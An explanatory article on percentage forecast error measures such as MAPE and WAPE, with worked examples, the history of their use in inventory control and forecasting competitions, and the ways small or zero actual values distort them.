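# Percentage forecast errors: where they came from, why they are easy to report, and how small and zero actual values break them

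## What a percentage forecast error is

A percentage forecast error is the difference between a forecast and the actual value, expressed as a percentage of the actual value. If a shop forecasts sales of 90 kettles and sells 100, the error is 10 kettles, or 10% of actual sales. Companies use these percentages to track how well they predict demand, and researchers use them to compare forecasting methods across many sets of data. The usual summary is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average of these percentages over a run of forecasts, ignoring plus and minus signs. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) noted that most textbooks recommended the MAPE and that it was the primary measure in the M-competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods. However, they advised against using it because it can be infinite or undefined on ordinary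 data.

Write y for the actual, the value that occurred, and f for the forecast. The forecast error is

e = y − f

so a forecast that is too high gives a negative error. Not everybody subtracts in this order. The textbook chapter *Error measures* takes the actual away from the forecast, because people expect a forecast that is too high to have a positive error. The workshop slides *Forecast Quality* (2026) put the actual first, as statisticians commonly do. The choice affects only the sign.

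Dividing the error by the actual gives the percentage error, and dropping the sign gives the absolute percentage error (APE):

Percentage error = 100 × (y − f) / y

APE = 100 × |y − f| / y

Over n forecasts, the two averages are

Mean percentage error = (sum of the n percentage errors) / n

MAPE = (sum of the n APEs) / n

In the mean percentage error, errors in opposite directions cancel, so it indicates bias, a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. The MAPE measures how far off the forecasts were, regardless of direction.

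Two other averages leave the error in the units of the data. They are the mean absolute error (MAE), which inventory texts call the mean absolute deviation or MAD, and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

### Four months by hand

Suppose the shop forecasts its kettle sales for four months.

| Month | Actual | Forecast | Error | Percentage error | APE |
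|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 90 | +10 | +10% | 10% |
| February | 80 | 100 | −20 | −25% | 25% |
| March | 125 | 100 | +25 | +20% | 20% |
| April | 50 | 60 | −10 | −20% | 20% |

The APEs add up to 75, so the MAPE is 75 / 4 = 18.75%. The signed percentages add up to −15, so the mean percentage error is −3.75%. The absolute errors add up to 65 kettles, so the MAE is 16.25 kettles. The squared errors are 100, 400, 625 and 100. Their average is 306.25, and the RMSE is the square root of that, 17.5 kettles.

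The forecast missed by the most kettles in March but by the largest percentage in February, because the shop sold far more kettles in March. The January and April forecasts both missed by 10 kettles, but April's percentage error is twice as large.

The plain errors add up to +5, so on average the shop forecast slightly too low. But the mean percentage error is negative, which suggests that it forecast too high. The signs differ because each error is divided by that month's sales. The two months in which the shop forecast too high were its two months of lowest sales, so those errors count for more as percentages.

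The RMSE is a little larger than the MAE here because squaring gives extra weight to big misses. With one very big miss, the two measures can rank forecasts differently. *Error measures* gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is a constant 11, and a second follows the zigzag but is always half a unit too low. The MAEs are 1 and 0.5, so the second forecast is better on that measure despite its bias. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10 and the forecasts stay the same, the MAEs become 1.8 and 1.5, and the second forecast still has the lower MAE. But the mean squared errors become 9 and 11.25, which give RMSEs of 3 and about 3.35, so the constant forecast has the lower RMSE.

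### Why errors in units do not average across products

For a single product, MAE and RMSE work well enough. The trouble starts with the second product.

*Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a forecasting textbook, tests several simple methods on two sets of data. One method, the naive forecast, repeats the last observed value for every period ahead. The test uses a holdout period, a stretch of data that the forecaster does not use in preparing the forecasts. The naive forecast had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 57.4 megalitres for quarterly Australian beer production and 54.4 points for the Dow Jones share index over 42 trading days. The two numbers are close, but they can't be meaningfully compared because they are in different units. Their average, 55.9, has no meaningful unit. If the brewers had kept their records in litres, the beer MAE would have been 57.4 million, and the share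 index would have had almost no effect on the average.

Using the same unit for every series does not solve this problem. Suppose a warehouse sells about 2,000 boxes of one product a month and about 30 of another. Method A has an MAE of 100 boxes on the first product and 15 on the second, while Method B has 115 and 3. A has the lower average MAE, 57.5 boxes to B's 59, because the large product's errors largely determine the average. Yet A's typical error on the small product is half of that product's sales, while B's is a tenth.

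Arnold Zellner claimed in 1986 that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the M-competition, since it had the lowest RMSE. Two years later, Christopher Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little influence. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount this in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*.

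Armstrong and Collopy then ran their own test on 191 series from the same competition. They split the series into subsamples, ranked the forecasting methods by accuracy within each subsample, and checked whether the rankings agreed. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the average was 0.20 for rankings by RMSE and 0.50 for rankings by MAPE. For forecasts one year ahead, they calculated that 49 series judged by MAPE would give a result as statistically significant as 170 judged by RMSE. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from scale, because the RMSE squares its errors as well as leaving them in units. The MAE would have separated the two effects, but it was not among the six measures in the test.

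Dividing the error by the actual value removes the unit, so the beer forecast has the same percentage error whether beer is measured in litres or barrels. The two naive forecasts that looked alike have very different percentage errors, with a MAPE of 14.18% for beer and 1.40% for the Dow Jones.

Both forecasts used the same method, and the share index moved little in 42 days compared with its level, so its smaller percentage error does not mean that it was forecast with ten times the skill. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that a MAPE of 1% is neither good nor bad in itself. It has to be compared with what a simple benchmark achieves on the same data.

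### What the ratio requires

Dividing by the actual value makes sense only on a scale where zero means "none", which statisticians call a ratio scale. Sales, weights and costs are measured on ratio scales, but temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit are not. The Math Doctors' *Percentage Change in Temperature?* explains that a percentage of a temperature depends on how far the temperature is above zero, and the zero points of these two scales are arbitrary.

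Suppose the forecast is 12°C and the actual temperature is 10°C. The error is 2°C, and the absolute percentage error (APE) is 20%. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast is 53.6°F and the actual is 50°F, so the APE is 7.2%. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the APE is about 0.7%.

The choice of temperature scale can also change which forecaster scores better. Suppose the temperature is 2°C one day and 20°C another. Anna misses by 1°C on the cold day and 4°C on the warm day, while Ben misses by 2°C on the cold day and 1°C on the warm day.

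| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, Celsius | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MAE, Fahrenheit | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| MAPE, Celsius | 35% | 52.5% |
| MAPE, Fahrenheit | 7.8% | 6.4% |

Ben has the lower MAE in both units. Anna has the lower MAPE in Celsius, but Ben has the lower MAPE in Fahrenheit. The cold day's actual temperature is close to zero in Celsius, so each degree of error that day adds ten times as much to MAPE as a degree of error on the warm day. In Fahrenheit, it adds almost twice as much.

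The actual values must also be positive. Suppose a company forecasts a profit of 10 million and makes a loss of 10 million. The error is −20 million, and dividing it by the actual value of −10 million gives a percentage error of +200%, which wrongly indicates that the forecast was too low. Dividing by the absolute value of the actual corrects the sign, but a quantity that can be negative can usually also be close to zero, which makes the percentage very large, or exactly zero, which makes it undefined. The monthly returns on Disney shares that Hyndman and Koehler use as an example include both negative values and exact zeros.

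*Forecast Quality* limits the MAPE to data that have a natural zero and whose actual values are all well above it. But Hewamalage and colleagues complain that they regularly find machine-learning papers applying the MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1, apparently in the belief that it works for any time series.

### One number for a range of outcomes

So far the forecast has been a single number, as it is in most business reports. Someone who forecasts sales of 60 kettles doesn't believe that sales will be exactly 60. The number summarizes a forecast distribution, which is the range of values that may occur, with their probabilities. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that forecasts should be distributions. People still ask for single numbers because a decision or a reporting rule needs one, or out of habit.

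The best summary of the possible values depends on the error measure. Suppose next month's sales are equally likely to be 20, 30, 40, 60 or 150. The mean is 60 and the median, the middle value, is 40.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (median) | 32 | 2,600 |
| 60 (mean) | 36 | 2,200 |

A forecast of 40 has the lowest expected absolute error. Raising it to 41 moves it one unit closer to two of the possible values (60 and 150) and one unit further from the other three, so the expected error goes up. Lowering it to 39 also raises the expected error, because the forecast moves closer to the two values below 40 but further from the other three. Only the number of values on each side matters, so 40 would still be the best forecast if the top value were 1,500.

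For squared error the distances matter too. The expected squared error of a forecast f always equals

variance + (mean − f)²

where the variance is the spread of the distribution around its mean, which no forecast can alter. Here it is 2,200. The second term is zero when the forecast is the mean, and for a forecast of 40 it is 20² = 400, which accounts for the 2,600 in the table. Taking a square root does not change the order, so the mean is also the forecast to give when the measure is RMSE.

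In a symmetric distribution the mean and the median are the same, so there is no need to choose between them. Sales distributions are often lopsided, with a long tail of unusually good months. The extreme case is intermittent demand, meaning demand that is zero in many periods, as for spare parts. If more than half the periods have no sales, the median is zero, and a forecast of zero for every period has the best MAE. The best forecast for APE is generally neither the mean nor the median.

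Gneiting shows how badly this can mislead with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and forecasts the true mean each day. A "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lower average squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the higher average absolute error, 0.97 to 0.96. The statistician does worse on absolute error because the median minimizes its expected value, and the price distribution is so skewed that its median is less than half its mean. When the statistician forecasts the median instead, the average absolute error drops to 0.86.

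Gneiting proposes either telling forecasters in advance which error measure will be used to judge them, or asking them for a particular summary, such as the mean, and scoring it with a measure suited to that summary. A company does neither if it asks its planners for "the forecast" and later grades them by MAPE.

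## Early computerised stock control: was the measure invented for inventory?

Hewamalage and colleagues write that percentage measures were first used for inventory series with very high volumes and no intermittency, because a percentage shows the loss in a form that is easy to communicate. This origin would help explain why the measures break on small and zero values, since the people who devised them would have had only large sales figures to deal with, but Hewamalage and colleagues cite no source for it. The workshop slides *Forecast Quality* state more briefly that the MAPE was originally meant for inventory counts, also without a source.

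The claim that the measure was invented for stock control is partly right. In 1960 a researcher in that field expressed his forecast errors as percentages of average sales to give readers an idea of their size, and his products sold in fairly large numbers. But dividing by average sales does not give the MAPE. The stock-control methods of the time used errors measured in units, and some of the inventories they were applied to contained many spare parts that hardly ever sold. Neither version of the claim includes an inventor, a company or a date.

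### Forecasts for thousands of products

In *Exponential smoothing*, Gardner (2005) traces the standard forecasting method of early stock control to the Second World War. Robert G. Brown, an analyst for the US Navy, developed a way to track submarines so that destroyers could aim their depth charges. In the early 1950s he adapted it to forecast demand, and one of his first applications was to spare parts in Navy inventories.

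The method, exponential smoothing, is a running average that gives most weight to recent sales. At the end of each month the computer moves the old average part of the way towards the new figure:

New average = old average + α × (new demand − old average)

The user chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. *IMPACT* (1962), IBM's manual for companies that wanted a computer to manage their stock, gives an example in which the old average is 19, the new demand is 21 and α is 0.1, so the new average is 19.2. The computer has to store only one number per product, whereas a twelve-month moving average needs twelve. According to Gardner, this saving led the Navy to adopt the method throughout its inventory systems during the 1950s.

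Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, tested a fuller version that Charles Holt had developed separately. Winters had in mind companies that applied ordering rules to tens or hundreds of thousands of products and needed new forecasts for all of them every week or month. His system kept a sales level, a trend and seasonal factors for each product. If the level is 1,500 units, the trend is 10 units a month and next month's seasonal factor is 1.2, the forecast is (1,500 + 10) × 1.2 = 1,812 units.

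Winters tried the forecasting system on three series. Two were sales series: monthly sales of a cooking utensil from the manufacturer's central warehouse, and two-monthly sales of one can size of one colour of paint. The third was the number of cellars dug each month in one area for a company's prefabricated houses, which is not a stock count. Winters used the first two or three years of each series to set the starting values, then forecast the remaining years one period at a time, making each forecast before the system took in that period's figure.

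### Winters divided by the average

Winters judged his forecasts by the standard deviation of their errors, which is the same as the RMSE if the forecasts are unbiased, as he assumed. He chose this measure because his forecasts were estimates of expected sales. Gneiting would later recommend matching the error measure to the summary being forecast, as Winters had done.

He compared his system with two simpler ones. The first used the average of the last two periods as its forecast, and the second used the average of the past year's sales, adjusted for the season.

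| | Cooking utensils | Paint | Cellars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of errors, Winters's system | 479 | 83.5 | 19.0 |
| Average of last two periods | 733 | 177.9 | 28.6 |
| Yearly average with seasonal factor | 512 | 97.5 | 22.6 |
| Winters's error divided by average sales | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The first three rows show which system did best on each series, but a reader cannot judge from errors of 479 utensils or 19 cellars how good the forecasts were. Winters added the last row to show this. In that row, paint has the least accurate forecasts, although its error in units is much smaller than that of the utensils. The ratios also imply average sales of roughly 1,545 utensils a month, 220 cans of paint every two months and 73 cellars a month, so none of the three was a slow seller.

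Winters explained the ratios by saying that, as an order of magnitude, about 65% of the forecasts would be within 31%, 38% and 26% of the sales that actually occurred. This is a little loose, because the 31% is a percentage of average sales and so always stands for the same 479 utensils. An error of 479 would be 16% of actual sales in a month when dealers bought 3,000 utensils, and 60% in a month when they bought 800.

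The percentages are also somewhat lower than a company using the system should expect. Winters tried many combinations of smoothing weights, kept the ones that gave the smallest errors for each series, and reported those errors as the accuracy of the system. A company would have to choose the weights before it knew the sales. He did show that the exact choice mattered little for two of the series. One set of weights for all three gave errors of 494 utensils, 85.5 cans and 22.2 cellars, which would raise only the ratio for cellars noticeably, from 0.26 to about 0.30.

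The difference between his ratio and a MAPE depends on the size of the smallest actual value. The forecasts for the four months of kettle sales in the previous section had an RMSE of 17.5 kettles. If April's sales had been lower and the shop had still forecast 10 kettles too many that month, the RMSE would have been the same.

| April sales | April forecast | RMSE | RMSE divided by average sales | MAPE |
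|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 17.5 | 19.7% | 18.75% |
| 5 | 15 | 17.5 | 22.6% | 63.75% |
| 0 | 10 | 17.5 | 23.0% | undefined |

With April sales of 50, the two percentages nearly agree. With April sales of 5, the MAPE more than triples, because April's absolute percentage error is 200%. Winters's ratio rises by only three percentage points, because one month of low sales has a limited effect on average sales. The ratio can't be calculated only if sales are zero in all four months.

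His ratio is closest to the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actuals, or equivalently the MAE divided by average sales. For the original kettle figures, the WAPE is 65 / 355, or 18.3%. Winters's paper is therefore good evidence that people in stock control wanted to see errors relative to sales, but it is an unlikely source of a measure that divides each error by its own actual.

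Winters again did not average percentage errors when he looked for a single set of weights for all three series. If he had added up errors of 479, 83.5 and 19, the utensils would have dominated the total. Instead, he calculated how far each set of weights raised the error above the smallest he had found for each series. One set gave errors 2% above the smallest for utensils, 2% for paint and 22% for cellars, and he added these to get a score of 26%. These are percentages of the smallest error, not of sales.

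### Safety stock needs an error in units

Stock control systems used the forecast error in their calculations. A company has to reorder a product before it runs out, and IBM's manual sets out how a computer should calculate when. If customers use 50 units a week, delivery takes two weeks, and the buyer checks the stock once a week, the buyer should reorder when stock falls to (2 + 1) × 50 = 150 units.

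This works only if the forecast is exactly right. The forecast is an average, so demand will exceed it about half the time, and a company that reorders at 150 will run out in about half of its order cycles. It therefore keeps extra units, called safety stock. Companies commonly set this at a fixed supply, such as one month's sales. IBM objected that a product selling 50 a month might never have sold more than 60, so a safety stock of 50 would leave 40 units on the shelf for years. It recommended setting safety stock from the forecast error instead, and called this "the most significant concept of scientific inventory management".

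Suppose two products each have an expected demand of 1,000 units while the company waits for a delivery. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 10 units for the first and 100 for the second. If errors follow a normal distribution, three standard deviations of safety stock will cover demand in 99.87% of order cycles. The company would therefore reorder the first product when stock falls to 1,030 units and the second when it falls to 1,300.

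Calculating a standard deviation for every product was slow, because division and square roots were among the slowest operations on a computer in 1962. IBM therefore used the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the inventory texts' name for the MAE. For normally distributed errors the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the MAD, so

Safety stock = safety factor × MAD

with a safety factor of 2.5 doing the work of two standard deviations. The computer could update the MAD by exponential smoothing, just as it updated average demand:

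New MAD = old MAD + α × (latest absolute error − old MAD)

If the old MAD is 10 units, the latest forecast misses by 20 and α is 0.1, the new MAD is 11 units. This update needs no division, whereas a running MAPE would have needed one for every product in every period. IBM did not make that comparison, and the manual's chapters on order points, safety stock and forecasting contain no percentage forecast error.

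A more serious objection than computing time is that a MAPE does not determine how many units to keep in stock, even when average sales are known. Suppose a product sells 50 units in half of its months and 150 in the other half. One forecaster misses by 10 units in the slow months and 30 in the busy ones, which is 20% each time. Another misses by 20 units, or 40%, in the slow months and is exactly right in the busy ones. Both have a MAPE of 20%, but the first has a MAD of 20 units and the second a MAD of 10. If a delivery takes one month and the safety factor is 2.5, the first forecaster needs 50 units of safety stock and the second needs 25. Winters's kind of ratio avoids this problem because multiplying it by average sales gives the error in units.

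IBM did need one figure that it could compare across products, to warn the user when a forecast had gone wrong. It added up the errors, with their signs, and divided the total by the MAD. If the forecast has no bias, the errors mostly cancel and this "tracking signal" stays close to zero. If it goes above 4 or below −4, somebody should look at the product. For the four months of kettle sales, the errors add up to +5 and the MAE is 16.25, so the signal is about 0.3, well within the limits. Like a percentage error, the signal has no unit, but its divisor is the typical size of past errors, so a month of zero sales doesn't break it.

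The percentage IBM offered managers measured service rather than forecast error. IBM defined service as the share of the value of orders that a company could fill from stock, and invited managers to ask how much more stock they would need to raise it from 98% to 99%.

### Stock that hardly sells

According to the claim, the series also had very high volumes and no intermittency. Winters's three series fit that description reasonably well, and much of the IBM manual is consistent with it. IBM classed products as having constant, trending or seasonal demand, and thought that most of a distributor's important products sold regularly enough to forecast weekly or monthly. It treated new products, fashion goods and promotions as special problems, and suggested that buyers might have to keep using their judgment for these.

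But even IBM's hypothetical wholesaler, with 10,988 products, had a long tail of products that brought in little money. The top 13 products brought in about $1.6 million a year, as much as the bottom 4,400, which averaged about $360 each. Some of these would have been cheap items that sold in quantity, but an item costing $50 would have sold only about seven times a year. By 1968 IBM was also selling to customers with less regular demand. IBM's *System 360 Inventory Control Application Description* (1968) gives the main purpose of its programs as controlling finished goods and service parts.

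The Navy had the problem in an extreme form. Brown had recommended the MAD in a 1963 book, and the Navy used it to set the levels at which it reordered supplies. *Some Remarks on Exponential Smoothing* (Zehna, 1966), a report for the Navy's supply command, criticised the practice. Brown had shown that the MAD is about 0.8 times the standard deviation for several common distributions, which is equivalent to IBM's factor of 1.25. Zehna replied that, of these distributions, only the normal had much to do with inventories. The usual assumption for slow-moving parts was a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events in a period when they occur at random and at a steady average rate.

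If average demand λ is below one unit per period, the ratio for a Poisson distribution is

MAD / standard deviation = 2 × √λ × e^(−λ)

Demand is zero in a fraction e^(−λ) of periods. The first and third columns below are Zehna's figures, and the other two follow from them.

| Average demand per period | Periods with zero demand | MAD / standard deviation | Estimated standard deviation as a share of the true one |
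|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.198 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.572 | 72% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.858 | 107% |
| 0.90 | 41% | 0.771 | 96% |

For a part that the Navy needs once in a hundred periods, multiplying the MAD by 1.25 gives a quarter of the true standard deviation, so the safety stock will be far too small. The rule works tolerably well once average demand reaches about half a unit per period. A percentage error would not help in any of these rows, because it would be undefined in 61% of periods when demand averages half a unit and in almost all periods when it averages 0.01.

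Zehna (1969), in *Forecasting Errors Using MAD*, then tested the Navy's method on products that should have suited it. He simulated ten products with normally distributed demand, averaging between 50 and 1,000 units, and estimated each one's standard deviation from the smoothed MAD and by the conventional formula. The MAD did worse for all ten. For a product averaging 900 units, with a true standard deviation of 90, the mean squared error of its estimate was 452, compared with 39 for the conventional formula. The Navy had preferred the MAD because it avoided a square root, but by 1969 a computer could take one in negligible time.

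Brown and Zehna both wanted to measure error in units. Zehna complained that Brown's way of estimating it was unreliable, but the alternatives he considered did not include a percentage of actual demand.

Brown's earlier book, *Statistical Forecasting for Inventory Control* (1959), is the most obvious place to look for an inventory origin. According to Gardner, it grew out of a talk on inventory demand that Brown gave in 1956. Gardner's account of the book's beginnings mentions no percentage measure. A later paper, *A New Look at Brown’s Dynamic Inventory System*, says the system in the book allows both demand and delivery times to vary at random, and adds that few people had used it. Neither account supports the idea that Brown invented the MAPE. The book may still contain a percentage measure somewhere, but Brown's work on forecasting demand had begun with spare parts, so he would have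 known about products that seldom sell.

### From the warehouse to the forecasting competition

The inventory records of the 1960s can show what people in stock control used, but not who first averaged percentage errors. The idea is simple enough that anyone checking forecasts of a town's population, a railway's freight or a country's output could have had it. Scientists routinely divide a measurement's error by the true value, and call the result the relative error. An example from another field that predates any in stock control would disprove the claim that the measure was invented for inventory, while an earlier example from a company's stock reports would strengthen it. Hewamalage and colleagues offer neither, and they do not say who first called the average a MAPE.

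The reason they give for the invention is also unsourced, but plausible. Winters wanted to convey accuracy, and expressing the error as a ratio to sales did that better than giving it as a number of utensils, though he did not describe the ratio as a loss function.

Researchers came to need such a measure as they tested forecasting methods on more series. Winters had three series and could print a separate result for each. In *Accuracy of Forecasting*, Makridakis and Hibon (1979) tested methods on 111 series to explain why earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. They presented the work at a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society, and suggestions from the discussion led to the M-competition, a larger study with 1,001 series.

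Makridakis and colleagues published its results in 1982 as *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods*. Seven experts, each responsible for particular methods, produced forecasts with 24 methods in all. They forecast between six and eighteen periods ahead, using only the past values of each series. Lusk, in *The Accuracy of Alternative Extrapolation Models*, describes the data as a variety of economic series and gives the number of methods as 21. No company was going to order stock from these forecasts, so nobody needed the errors in units. The organizers needed to say which methods had done best over a thousand series measured in different units. Averaging the errors in their original units was a poor way to do this, as Chatfield's re-examination of the RMSE rankings later showed.

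The competition, the best-known comparison of forecasting methods of its time, used several measures, with the RMSE and the MAPE as the primary ones. The MAPE divides each error by the actual value for the same period, which Winters had avoided doing. Ten years later Armstrong and Collopy noted that researchers seemed to prefer measures without units, and that the MAPE was perhaps the most widely used of them. Another option, which they called "Percent Better", was to count how often a method beat the naive forecast. That count involves no division by sales, but it ignores how much the method won or lost by.

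## Company accuracy reports: why managers are given a percentage

A company with a thousand products has much the same problem as the organizers of the M-competition, and the readers of its accuracy reports may know no statistics. If a planner tells them that the forecasts missed by 62 units on average, they will want to know how many units the company normally sells, but they probably won't ask if the planner says 20%. A percentage has no unit, so a manager can use it to compare forecast accuracy for kettles and toasters, or for France and Germany.

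Tichy (2023), in *Time to Retire the MAPE*, wants companies to give up the measure, but accepts that it has lasted largely because managers and executives find it easy to understand. Morlidge, in *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* (2013), recalls drawing up requirements for an error measure at a multinational company, including that it be simple to calculate and easy to explain to non-experts. The Swiss business school IMD regards forecast accuracy as the one top-level figure that organizations care about, and forecast bias as a figure for supply-chain specialists.

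Companies also have too many forecasts to read one at a time. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) surveyed 120 forecasters for *Against your better judgment?*, and the median forecaster was responsible for 350 items. One retail forecaster had 75,000 items in 450 stores, or about 34 million forecasts. Planning software therefore calculates a percentage for each item, and planners can sort by it. Wilhelmsen's *Forecast Measures*, a help page for one such program, says that the items with the highest MAPE should benefit from better forecasts.

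### How many companies use it

Gneiting collected the results of four surveys of forecasting practice. In the best known, *Forecasting technique familiarity, satisfaction, usage, and application* (1995), Mentzer and Kahn questioned 207 forecasting executives by mail. Carbone and Armstrong ran a survey in 1982, and McCarthy and colleagues ran another in 2006.

| Survey | Respondents using absolute percentage errors |
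|---|---|
| Carbone and Armstrong (1982) | 9% |
| Mentzer and Kahn (1995) | 52% |
| McCarthy and colleagues (2006) | 45% |
| Fildes and Goodwin (2007) | 44% |

The jump after 1982 may have arisen partly because Carbone and Armstrong surveyed academics as well as practitioners. The three later surveys agree fairly well. In the last of them, 32% of respondents used the MAE and 9% the RMSE, while 25% did not name any measure. About 59% of the 90 or so who named one used the MAPE. Almost all the respondents were attending conferences for forecasting practitioners, so they were probably more interested in measuring errors than the average company forecaster.

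Researchers use squared errors more often than percentage errors. Gneiting counted 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that averaged forecast errors. Squared errors appeared in 21 and absolute percentage errors in 8. He suggests that businesses favour percentages because they mostly forecast sales, demand and costs, which are never negative.

There is less evidence for recent years. According to *Mean Absolute Percentage Error Has Served Its Duty and Should Now Retire*, an article from the planning-software company Blue Yonder, a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner found that the MAPE was the most popular measure in sales and operations planning. The article gives neither the percentage of companies using it nor the number surveyed. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), more than three-quarters of planning leaders named forecast inaccuracy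 and misalignment as their most pressing internal challenge. This suggests that companies still care about accuracy, but it doesn't show which measure they use.

### Whether the percentage is a loss

It is easy to check whether a percentage error shows the "percentage loss", as Hewamalage and colleagues believe, if each unit of error costs the company a fixed share k of the product's price, whether the forecast is too high or too low. For one product with price p, sales y and forecast f, the error costs k × p × |y − f| and the revenue is p × y, so

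Cost / revenue = k × |y − f| / y

which is k times the APE. For one product in one month, then, a percentage error does show the loss as a share of sales, up to the constant k.

For several products together, the company's loss as a share of revenue is

Total cost / total revenue = k × (sum of p × |y − f|) / (sum of p × y)

If all the products have the same price, p cancels out and the fraction that remains is the WAPE. The WAPE is also an average of the APEs, but a weighted one. Each product's weight is its share of total sales:

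WAPE = sum of [(y / total y) × APE]

This works because multiplying each APE by its own y turns it back into an error in units. *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE* (Kolassa and Schütz, 2007) describes the MAD/mean ratio, another name for the WAPE, in the same way.

The two averages can be far apart. Take a company with one large product, one medium-sized product and one that hardly sells.

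| Product | Sales | Forecast | Absolute error | APE | Weight in MAPE | Weight in WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% | 33.3% | 90.7% |
| B | 100 | 110 | 10 | 10% | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 33.3% | 0.2% |

The MAPE is (5 + 10 + 100) / 3 = 38.3%. The WAPE is 62 / 1,102 = 5.6%. Most of the MAPE comes from an error of two units.

If every product sells for €10 and each unit of error costs 20% of the price, the 62 units of error cost €124. Revenue is €11,020, so the loss is 1.1% of revenue, which is 20% of the WAPE. A manager who took 20% of the MAPE instead would expect to lose 7.7% of revenue, or about €845.

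The MAPE gives the right answer only in special cases, such as when all the products bring in the same revenue. If A cost €10, B €100 and C €5,000, each would bring in €10,000. The errors would cost €100, €200 and €2,000, a total of €2,300 on revenue of €30,000. That is 7.7%, the same as the MAPE. The WAPE would be badly wrong because it counts a unit of C the same as a unit of A. To show the loss at any set of prices, a company has to add up both errors and sales in money.

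Even then, the calculation assumes that a surplus costs as much per unit as a shortage. The Institute for Supply Management's *The Monthly Metric* (2024) points out that forecasting too high ties up money in stock, while forecasting too low risks running out. Among respondents to Fildes and Goodwin's survey who thought one was worse, 64% said that forecasting too low cost more. Stephan Kolassa, writing in the practitioner journal *Foresight* (2008), expects the answer to vary by product. Excess stock may cost more than lost sales for fresh produce, and less for canned goods. A single percentage that treats both mistakes alike can't show a company's losses when their costs are very different.

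Sometimes the user wants equal weights. Blue Yonder gives the example of forecasting countries' gross domestic product to guide policies that should suit large and small countries equally well. One model is wrong by 3% for the United States and 200% for Tuvalu, and another by 4% and 10%. The second model has the lower MAPE, at 7% against 101.5%. The first has a slightly lower WAPE, at about 3% against 4%, because the American economy is some 380,000 times larger than Tuvalu's and Tuvalu's error barely affects the total. For a company, though, losing 5% of sales on its best-selling product is a much bigger problem than losing 5% on a product hardly anyone buys.

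### Different formulas with the same name

Many planners calculate the WAPE and call it the MAPE. The WAPE is also commonly called the WMAPE, or "weighted mean absolute percentage error". IBF's *WMAPE*, a glossary entry from the Institute of Business Forecasting, a professional organization, describes MAPE itself as "where errors are weighted by sales volume". Demand Planning's *MAPE formula forecasting* (2018), a short post on another of the institute's sites, has MAPE in its title but says that most companies favour the WMAPE formula. It gives no figures to support this.

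Other companies divide each error by the forecast instead of the actual. Fildes and Goodwin studied four organizations in detail and found that the software in two of them did this. They warned that a forecaster can distort this version by inflating the forecast. If actual sales are 50, a forecast of 100 gives an error of 50%, while a forecast of 25 gives 100%, although the second forecast is closer.

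All of these formulas can produce a figure that a company reports as its MAPE. For products A, B and C, the results are:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of errors divided by actuals (MAPE) | 38.3% |
| Average of errors divided by forecasts | 21.5% |
| Total error divided by total actuals (WAPE) | 5.6% |

Someone who ticks "MAPE" on a questionnaire may be using either of the other two calculations, so the 44% and 52% who reported using MAPE in the earlier surveys may include people who don't use its formula.

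It also makes companies difficult to compare. Gilliland (2012), in *More on forecasting benchmarks*, discusses a survey that reported average forecast errors of 39% for consumer packaged goods and 36% for chemicals. It was unclear how the survey had calculated them. Gilliland wrote that if companies had used different measures, he was not sure how anyone could combine them into an industry average.

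### "Forecast accuracy" and its cut-off at zero

Many companies prefer to report how accurate their forecasts were instead of how wrong. They subtract the percentage error from 100%, so an error of 20% becomes an accuracy of 80%. An error above 100% would give a negative accuracy, so they usually count it as zero. Katti (2008), in *Some Observations on the Measurement of Forecast Error and Accuracy*, writes the rule as

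Accuracy = the larger of (100% − APE) and 0%

Katti considers this correct because he regards 0% as the worst forecast possible. But the rule hides differences between errors above 100%. In his table of made-up products, one product has an error of 5,400% and another has an error of 163%, but both have an accuracy of 0%.

For product C, which sold two units, almost every forecast gets the same score.

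| Forecast for C | Error in units | APE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 too low | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 too high | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 too high | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 3 too high | 150% | 0% |
| 40 | 38 too high | 1,900% | 0% |

A planner who cuts the forecast from 40 to 5 saves the company from ordering 35 units it would not have sold, but the accuracy report shows no improvement. If the company bases bonuses on accuracy, the planner has no reason to work on such a product unless they can bring the error below 100%.

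The average accuracy also depends on when the company applies the cut-off. With a forecast of 40 for C, the accuracies of the three products are 95%, 90% and 0%, which average 61.7%, the same as with a forecast of 4. If the company averages the percentage errors first, the MAPE is 638.3% and the accuracy is 0%. If it starts from the WAPE, which is 98 / 1,102 or 8.9%, the accuracy is 91.1%. A manager who sees only the final figure cannot tell which method produced it.

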